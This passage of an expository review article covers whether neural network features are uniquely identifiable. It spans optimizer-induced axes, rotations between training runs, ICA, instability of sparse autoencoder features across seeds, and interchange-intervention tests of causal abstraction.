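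Most language models, however, are trained with an optimizer called Adam, which sets the step size separately for each weight. A simplified version moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (3.16, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.95, 0.32) in the old axes. The path of training therefore depends on the axes the programmer chose for the weights.

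Earlier researchers had found unusual features lined up with single coordinates of the residual stream, and in 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suggested that the Adam optimizer was the cause. They also showed, according to Brown and colleagues, that transformers can learn a residual stream with no preferred axes. So the task doesn't seem to require features to line up with single coordinates.

### How strong is the preference?

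de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the preference in 12 language models from six families. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and recorded the activations in the residual stream. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then computed the correlation again on sentences they had held back. They repeated this after rotating one model's stream at random, which keeps all distances between representations but replaces the axes.

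The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small, but the native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. Random axes do almost as well because each coordinate is matched with the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates. Two copies of the same model with different random seeds reached 0.30 with native axes, and rotating the axes lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

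The native axes also had an advantage when de Varda and colleagues compared the models with brain scans of people reading the sentences. A random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They also looked for single coordinates that track linguistic features, including ratings of how pleasant a word is. The native axes did better in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the feature.

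But the best rotation they could find matched other models and linguistic features far better than the native axes did. One rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks together did as well as a separate rotation for each. The models therefore have axes that suit these features well, but an observer has to know the features to find those axes.

Training seems to produce most of the preference for the native axes. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of models from Pythia, a family of open language models with several published training runs per size. Before training, the advantage of the native axes was about 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.009 to 0.017, and most of the growth came late in training. They suggest, but haven't tested, that Adam may make some coordinates of the stream depend mainly on a few hidden neurons, whose axes the nonlinearity fixes.

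The researchers also fitted linear readouts for the linguistic features. These readouts concentrated more of their weight on a few coordinates in the native axes than after random rotations. The researchers take this to mean that a model reads each feature from a small number of units. But they fitted the readouts themselves, so the result shows where the information is easy to find, not which units the model uses.

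### Do separate runs differ by a random rotation?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models with different random seeds and, for pairs of models, found the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, failed when moved from one model to another but worked well after this rotation.

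Three tests suggested that R is a rotation drawn at random:

- Its distance from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, averaged 31.99. For a random rotation of 512 coordinates we would expect about 32.00.
- Its eigenvalues, which are complex numbers on a circle, had the same distribution as those of random rotations.
- Its distance from the nearest reordering of the coordinates was 29.6, which according to McCann is what one would expect for a random rotation.

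The first two tests could not have detected shared axes. The squared distance from the identity is 2n minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so it is close to 2n whenever each coordinate of one model is unrelated to the coordinate in the same position in the other. This would usually be true even if the two models had exactly the same axes in a different order. A random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, which gives a distance of about 31.97, and the eigenvalues of such a reordering also lie almost evenly around the circle.

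The third test rules out that two runs have the same axes in a different order, but de Varda and colleagues don't claim that they do. In the Pythia runs they followed, from 14 to 410 million parameters, the native axes improved the correlation by less than 0.02. A rotation can line up the coordinates slightly better than chance and still look random in McCann's tests. If de Varda and colleagues are right, the rotation between two runs is nearly but not exactly random. This is little help to someone who wants to read values from single coordinates of the stream, because most of what each coordinate represents still differs from run to run.

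The meaning of a direction can also change between runs. McCann took three directions from one Pythia model, including one that separates positive from negative sentences, and added them to the activations of other models without rotating them. This disturbed the other models' predictions between 1.8 and 10 times as much as it disturbed the original's. The axes also rotate within a run. At one layer of one model, the rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 was about half as far from the identity as the rotation between two separate runs.

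An experimenter can even choose the axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 model and pushed the earlier layers' coordinates to be uncorrelated in a basis drawn at random before training. The models used this basis and did as well on later tests as ordinary models. After Oskin aligned the readouts of two ordinary models trained from different seeds, their directions for a given concept were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be.

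Some directions don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because they rotate with the rest of the network. One is the readout's direction for the token the model currently predicts, which Guda (2026) uses in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda found that the activations most relevant to the prediction occupy a narrow region around this direction, and that the region's size hardly depends on the model's width. The weight vector w of a value readout is another such direction, but this single direction gives the total value of a state without splitting it into features.

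### When the output layer is the same every time

Unlike a single score, a language model's many outputs can fix its final representation up to a linear map. The model's probability for the next token y after the text x has the form

log q(y | x) = η(x)ᵀt(y) − A(x).

Here η(x) is the final representation, t(y) is a vector for the token, and A(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that if two such models always give the same probabilities, then η(x) = Lη′(x) for one invertible matrix L that works for every text. The proof is short:

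1. Choose n + 1 tokens y₀, …, yₙ, where n is the number of coordinates of η.
2. In each model, subtract the log probability of y₀ from those of the others. A(x) cancels, and because the probabilities agree, η(x)ᵀ(t(yᵢ) − t(y₀)) = η′(x)ᵀ(t′(yᵢ) − t′(y₀)).
3. Put the differences between token vectors into the columns of two matrices, M and M′. The n equations become Mᵀη(x) = M′ᵀη′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, L = (Mᵀ)⁻¹M′ᵀ.

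The last step requires token vectors that differ in n independent directions, which a large vocabulary allows.

Suppose the robot chooses between delivering, recharging and waiting, with scores of 3d + b, d − b and 0. Relative to waiting, the log odds are 3d + b for delivering and d − b for recharging. Any network with two final coordinates and the same choice probabilities must represent both of these quantities, which add up to 4d. So its final layer contains d and b in linear form, although it may store them as d and t.

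To extend the argument from models with equal probabilities to separate training runs, Nelson and colleagues also assume that almost every text has a single best set of probabilities, not necessarily the true ones, and that the model can produce it. But real runs only come close to this optimum, and Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Nielsen and co-workers that a small difference in probabilities, as measured by the usual training loss, doesn't guarantee similar representations.

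### Inner layers, up to a rotation

The main contribution of Nelson and colleagues concerns representations that pass through further nonlinear layers before the output. They call these near-identifiable up to a set of changes if, for any two optimal runs f and f′, some change h from that set gives

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. Let g stand for the layers after f. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

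- every optimal run computes the same overall function g(f(x));
- g is smooth and never gives two representations the same output;
- g stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L;
- the representations fill a convex region, one without holes or dents.

Under these assumptions, the representations of two runs differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, apart from an error of at most c·√(2L + L²)·Δ. Here Δ is the largest distance between two representations, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

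This is because g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so applying g and then undoing g′ turns the first run's representation into the second's. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is zero, the combined map can only rotate, reflect and shift, as with the local isometries discussed earlier, and if L is small, it is close to such a map.

The guarantee is numerically weak. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the error bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, meaning the later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14%. The theorem is more useful as a reason to expect agreement when the later layers distort distances only slightly than as a bound on a real network's error.

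It also doesn't apply to a value function with a single output, because a smooth function can't give every point of a plane a different number. For the inner layers of language models, the proof has a gap. It treats the final representation as fixed, but Roeder's theorem fixes it only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. One could close the gap by extending g to the log probabilities, which are the same in every optimal run, and assuming that the extended map preserves distances.

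### Using ICA to remove the rotation

Linear ICA can find a rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the representations from two runs agree up to a linear map and an error of ε, then whitening both and applying ICA makes them agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with an error of Kε + K′ε². K and K′ depend on the spread of the representations and on the ICA method.

ICA can give both runs the same axes even if the representation doesn't consist of independent factors and the world contains none. This assumes only that ICA finds a clear optimum, which is unique except for the order and signs of the axes and doesn't move far when the data changes slightly.

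Nelson and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to conclude that these axes are the true factors. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the network must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that turns factors into observations must itself nearly preserve distances. Their example is a picture of a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it started, so distances in the picture match distances in position. If the square's size can also vary, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one, and the match is only approximate.

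### Four experiments

The first experiment tested whether less distortion leads to more agreement. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how strongly the nonlinearity bends its inputs. As the decoder came closer to preserving distances, the two autoencoders in a pair agreed better up to a rotation, even though their reconstructions weren't perfect. But the least distorted networks were fully linear, so the experiment doesn't show that a strongly nonlinear network can reach the same agreement.

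The second compared existing models. The table gives the average error left after the best alignment of each kind, as a share of the largest distance between two representations. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and ResNet-18 classifies photographs.

| Two separately trained models | Best reordering | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
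| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Reordering the original coordinates left the largest error in every row, which fits McCann's finding that separate runs don't share their axes. ICA closed 25% to 59% of the gap in error between the best reordering and the best rotation. Unlike the best rotation, it didn't use information about which representations belong to the same input.

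The results are weaker for Pythia. Even the best linear map left an error of 0.131, although the theorem for the output layer predicts zero for perfect training. This error is substantial because most pairs of representations are closer together than the most distant pair. The Pythia and ResNet rows cover only the second-to-last layer, so in this experiment only the masked autoencoders test the new theorem about inner layers. The researchers measured all of these errors on the models' training data.

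In the third experiment, they tested whether ICA recovers true factors from an ordinary autoencoder. They scored how far each learned coordinate responds to only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over four sets of pictures, ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. The improvement was large for simple computer-generated shapes, from 0.34 to 0.79, but tiny for photographs of a real robot, from 0.42 to 0.44. They chose the best training settings using the true factors, which are normally unknown, as did the earlier work they compared with.

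The fourth experiment used a large masked autoencoder for microscope pictures of cells. A classifier had to look at pictures from laboratory plates it hadn't seen in training and tell whether researchers had disabled a particular gene. Differences between plates can mislead such a classifier. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so its accuracy depends on the axes.

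For the gene MTOR, the classifier had a 66.3% chance of ranking a treated sample above an untreated one with the original coordinates, and 69.0% after whitening. Adding ICA raised this to 70.5%, while adding a random rotation instead lowered it to 67.9%. ICA also gave the best result for the other five genes. The gains are modest, but the comparison with a random rotation shows that they come from the choice of axes. These axes help a classifier that the researchers added, but the autoencoder's own decoder could use any others.

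### Shared axes and values

The masked autoencoders agreed best in these comparisons. They are trained to fill in missing parts of images and have no value function to rank outcomes. Agreement on axes can therefore arise entirely from the data and the training task.

ICA can't add the missing information about values, because it uses only the activations, not the weights that turn them into a score. Suppose two owners each train a robot network, one on the value 3d + b and the other on b − d, where d is deliveries and b is charge. If both networks represent d and b, and these are independent and not Gaussian, ICA will find the same axes in both, although more deliveries raise the value in one and lower it in the other.

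Comparing the weights as well doesn't show which features are the network's own. Suppose two networks both compute the value as 3d + b, and ICA recovers d and b from each. An observer who replaces b with the total t = d + b in both networks will also find perfect agreement, this time with weights of 2 on d and 1 on t. If two runs agree under one description, they still agree after we re-describe both in the same way. The agreement shows that the procedure is reproducible, but an observer still has to justify choosing ICA over another procedure.

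Runs can also agree on something false. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With enough data, everyone will get the same line, and its slope will be identifiable, even though the process that produced the data has no single slope.

A network can have axes of its own even if other training runs produce different features. Rotating the neurons of Brown and colleagues' classifier ruined it, so that network depended on its particular axes, even though another run would have put different features on them. A claim about what one network values can be true even if other runs differ, but a claim that the training task leads networks to value a certain feature must hold across random seeds.

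## Do sparse autoencoders find one correct set of features?

ICA finds at most as many features as the representation has coordinates, but a language model whose representations have 768 coordinates probably represents many thousands of concepts. Only a few of those concepts are relevant to any one word. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

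An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a code z, a list of K feature activations that are nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + … + z_K d_K + b.

The directions d₁ to d_K make up the dictionary, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_K|),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest activations. In most SAEs the activations can't be negative.

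Suppose the delivery robot spends each shift either delivering or charging, and its network represents the amount of each along its own direction in a plane. Every activation vector then lies on one of two lines. A dictionary with directions along those lines needs one active feature per shift, while a rotated dictionary needs two, so sparsity favors the first. Sparsity identifies the lines even though the amounts aren't independent, since one is always zero when the other isn't. It could also identify three or more lines in the same plane.

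### When is a sparse description unique?

Take a known dictionary whose directions have length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that no vector has two different descriptions with at most k active features each if

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

To prove this, suppose two different descriptions of this kind gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Let c be the coefficient with the largest absolute value in this combination. The other terms must cancel c along its direction, but each contributes at most μ|c| there, so together they contribute at most (2k − 1)μ|c|. If μ is below the limit, this is less than |c|, so the sum can't be zero.

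When the dictionary is unknown, the data must also be varied enough. For example, if two features were always active together in the same proportion, nobody could tell them from a single feature.

Real SAEs don't come close to meeting the condition on μ. A typical one has 4,096 features for 768 coordinates, with 40 active at a time, so μ would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.03, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a weaker guarantee that lets the number of active features grow with 1/μ², but it guarantees only that no similar dictionary does better. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider high overlap probably unavoidable in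 language models because the features are correlated.

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, temperatures and colours along curves. Suppose the values of a concept are spread evenly around a circle. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can describe every point with at most two active features, but so can the same four directions rotated by any angle. An SAE can also cover the circle with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the existence of several solutions is one reason SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features.

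### A merged feature and its weight

Suppose a network represents "blue" along the direction (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and computes a score from them with weights of 3 and −1. All the squares in the data are blue, but some blue objects have other shapes. One SAE learns "blue" and "square", and another learns "blue" and a merged feature, "blue square", along (1, 1).

| Object | Activations | First SAE | Second SAE | Score |
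|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, not square | (1, 0) | blue | blue | 3 |
| Blue and square | (1, 1) | blue + square | blue square | 2 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For a linear score wᵀh, the weight of feature i is wᵀdᵢ, so the first SAE gives 3 for "blue" and −1 for "square", and the second gives 3 for "blue" and 2 for "blue square". An observer with the first SAE would report that the network assigns negative value to squares, while an observer with the second would find only positive weights. Both SAEs imply that a blue square scores 1 less than another blue object, but the second observer has to subtract one weight from the other to find this.

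The second SAE is sparser because it uses only one active feature per object. Its L1 penalty is also lower. If we scale the merged direction to length 1, its activation for a blue square is 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for the separate features. So training for sparsity would produce the merged feature even if the network computed colour and shape separately.

If the data also includes squares of other colours, with activations of (0, 1), the second SAE can't represent them, since it would have to subtract "blue" from "blue square" and its activations can't be negative. With room for a third feature, it could have "blue", "square" and "blue square", and still need only one active feature per object. A larger dictionary therefore gives an SAE more opportunity to merge features.

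### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the same effect with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for each object. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active for each object.

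The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and copied features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE, with cosine similarities below 0.7, tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. More similar features tended to make the reconstructions worse until the researchers removed their counterparts from the smaller SAE.

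To test whether large SAEs merge features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, became a sum of features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so most of these sums are rough. They show that another description exists, but not that "scientist" is more basic than "Einstein".

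Features can also split as the dictionary grows. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64 text became three features, including one for letters and one for digits. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem, absorption, where a general feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short" because a feature for that word already covers it. The weight on "starts with S" would then leave out some words that start with S.

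### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on the same network and data, with the same dictionary size, and changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Because the SAEs were all trained on the same activations, differences between them can't come from rotations between training runs of the language model.

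They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the similarity of the paired directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

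Many of these unshared features still had clear meanings, so an observer can't tell from a feature's description whether it is shared. The SAEs shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at a time, and they shared more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser criterion that compares only decoder directions, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They then switched off random groups of stable features and, separately, groups of unstable features four times as large, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstructions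 and to the model's predictions.

So the reproducible features contribute the most on ordinary text. But this comparison could miss a feature that matters greatly in a rare situation, which is a concern for anyone looking for values. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

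### How many features should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. When they allowed the SAE 11 active features, it recovered all 50. When they allowed 18, it still learned many of them correctly, but when they allowed only 5, every learned feature was a mixture.

Training produced the mixtures because they reduced the error. With 5 active features, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had an error of 4.88. In the coloured-shapes example, if an SAE may use only one feature for a blue square, using "blue" alone leaves an error of 1, while using the merged feature leaves none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that with too few active features, the true dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

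Nobody knows the right number of active features for real models, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing. In the artificial data, the learned directions overlapped least when the number was right. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features, and features were also most useful for detecting known concepts at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The researchers caution that the overlap curve is sometimes almost flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out numbers that are far too low than for finding the best one.

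This makes agreement between seeds harder to interpret. When Gerasimov and colleagues lowered the number of active features from 80 to 32, the share of stable features rose from 50% to 62%. If the right number is near 200, the lower setting makes the features more reproducible but probably also more mixed.

### Does more data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors. They compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million vectors, using the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of features that matched in Gemma-2-2B.

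| Training data | SAE with L1 penalty | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. More data clearly made the features more reproducible, but reconstruction was close to its final quality with far less data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are reproducible.

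These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same features, provided that training finds the optimum and all optimal SAEs have the same features. More data can bring an SAE closer to a unique set of features only if one exists. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

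### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that the main dimensions from one run describe the unstable features of another run almost as well as that run's own main dimensions do. The unstable features are therefore not random noise. Runs with different seeds seem to find the same region of the representation and divide it up differently.

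They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. Nearly every SAE recovered the first 80, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable, though they don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

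For a linear score, two SAEs trained from different seeds could then use different directions in the plane, with different weights, and still give the same total contribution for the plane. A table of contributions would therefore stay the same across seeds if it had a single row for the plane instead of a row for each direction.

### Making the features identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask what would make separate runs agree on both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. For example, if a dictionary contains four different directions in one plane, one encoder can describe every point in the plane with the first two and another with the last two.

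Their theorem guarantees approximate agreement under four assumptions:

- both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with a small error;
- if we pool the features active on any two inputs, their directions are close to perpendicular;
- features occur in varied combinations, so that no two are always active together;
- the activations within each combination vary freely over some region.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

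They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first lets activations be negative, so one feature can stand for a concept and its opposite. The second penalises overlap between features that are likely to be active together. For the coloured shapes, this penalty is 0 for "blue" and "square" but 0.5 for "blue" and "blue square", so it discourages merging. The third gives the encoder five steps instead of one to find a good code.

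The table shows how well two runs agreed on which features were active. A score of 1 means they always activated the same features, and a score of 0 means they never activated a feature in common. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
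| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the full method solved the problem almost completely. On real activations, its runs agreed less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. For Pythia, simply allowing negative activations worked best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck before it reaches the optimum, but the networks may also violate the assumptions. As with ICA, agreement between runs wouldn't show that the network uses the shared features.

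A more practical approach is to pool features from many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often, then trained these SAEs briefly. The new SAEs had far fewer unstable features than ordinary SAEs and reconstructed activations almost as well.

Researchers can also change the network to fit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chen and co-workers, who fine-tuned a language model around a fixed SAE so that its activations became sparse combinations of the SAE's features, while largely preserving the model's performance. Miller and co-workers trained the model and the SAE together and pushed the SAE's feature directions to be perpendicular, which makes the description of each activation vector unique. But a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 perpendicular directions, so the directions in a larger dictionary can only be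 approximately perpendicular.

With this approach, researchers partly choose the features instead of discovering them. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants a model that is easier to inspect. But the resulting table of values describes the modified model, and the original may have computed its scores differently.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Several different dictionaries can be useful, and none has to be the only correct one.

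Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make this reply more specific in *Position*, arguing that SAEs are best suited to discovering concepts that the researcher couldn't have named in advance. For example, researchers have used them to find which topics predict how many people click on a headline. When the concept is already known, simpler methods often do better. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the original activations.

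Uniqueness matters little when researchers use an SAE to find hypotheses, because they can test each one without the SAE, for instance by labelling new headlines by topic and counting clicks. An SAE trained from another seed may produce different topics, and both lists can be right. Similarly, a safety auditor who finds a suspicious feature can confirm the problem in the model's behaviour.

But the auditor can't conclude from one SAE that a model has no feature for deception, since an SAE trained from another seed might have found one. The reply also doesn't cover a claim that a network values squares at −1. Testing the network on more blue squares would confirm that they score 2, which fits both SAEs. To defend the −1, the observer needs evidence that the network treats "square" as a separate feature.

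## Can experiments on activations show which features are real?

One way to test whether a network treats "square" as a separate feature is to change that feature inside the network and measure the score. But observers with different SAEs make different edits, and both can see their predictions come true. A blue square, for example, has activations (1, 1) and a score of 2. An observer with the first SAE removes "square", which leaves (1, 0) and raises the score to 3, as the weight of −1 predicts. An observer with the second SAE removes "blue square", which leaves (0, 0) and lowers the score to 0, as the weight of 2 predicts.

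One might discount the second edit because no object in the data produces the activations (0, 0). Researchers often avoid arbitrary edits by copying values from another real input. They then compare the result with the algorithm the network supposedly follows, which makes the test more demanding.

### Swapping one variable in a small network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network that checks whether two statements are both true. The proposed algorithm stores the truth of the first statement in a variable V₁ and that of the second in V₂, and answers "true" if both are true. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false as x₁ and x₂. It computes two hidden activations,

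h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. To test whether h₁ plays the role of V₁, we can use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, (0, 1). The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94), and the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1). The hidden activations are (0.60, 1.28).
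3. Return to the base input, but replace h₁ with its value from the source. The activations are now (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. V₁ becomes true and V₂ already was, so the answer is "true".

The outputs differ, so h₁ does not play the role of V₁. But the hidden layer only rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first of these coordinates and then redo the rotation, we get the activations for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

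The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that translates activations into coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. If every swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that have the same effect in both. Geiger and colleagues learn the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the effects match.

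They tried this on a network that compares two pairs of objects and checks whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). They found a rotation with 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that first works out w = x and y = z separately. They also reached 100% with a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, using a variable that recorded whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But closer analysis showed that this variable consisted of separate representations of the two words. The swaps had moved both at once, so the perfect score didn't show that the model had already worked out how the words were related.

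### Any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- one could list all possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital pictures;
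- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The small network above illustrates the proof. A roundabout algorithm could first work out whether the two statements differ in truth, then answer "true" if the first is true and they don't differ. To match this algorithm to the network, we can choose an alignment map that sends the activations for (0, 0) to the point (1, 1), those for (0, 1) to (2, 2), those for (1, 0) to (3, 3), and those for (1, 1) to (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, with 2 and 3 meaning "they differ", and the second coordinate is spare.

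With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives the point (3, 4), which no input produces. The map can therefore translate this point back into any activations not already assigned to another point. The algorithm outputs "false" after this swap, so we choose activations for which the network also outputs "false". If we do the same for the other 11 mixed points, the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap. There are always enough unused activations, because the inputs form a list while the activations fill a continuous space.

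Whoever built the map wrote into it the right answers about whether the statements differ, so the network never has to compute them. An observer does much the same thing by using the value itself as a coordinate to make a value function additive. In both cases, the change of coordinates contains the result that the features were supposed to explain.

The theorem covers networks that choose between answers, such as one that decides whether a robot should deliver or recharge. If the map is unrestricted, swaps could work perfectly whether we hypothesize that the network compares deliveries with charge, deliveries with the total, or any other quantities that determine the right choice.

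### Random networks pass the test

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps using reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

One of their tasks was indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and continues with Kristi giving something to someone. The model should complete it with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In models with random weights, which can't do the task, the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy at every size. So in practice a map can succeed even when the theorem's last assumption fails.

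The main task was to compare two pairs. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy in small networks with random weights, although guessing would get about half right because there are only two possible answers. In trained networks, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two comparisons. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so their results did not point to any such location.

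Every kind of map failed for an algorithm that copies the first object; accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, since the network's activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

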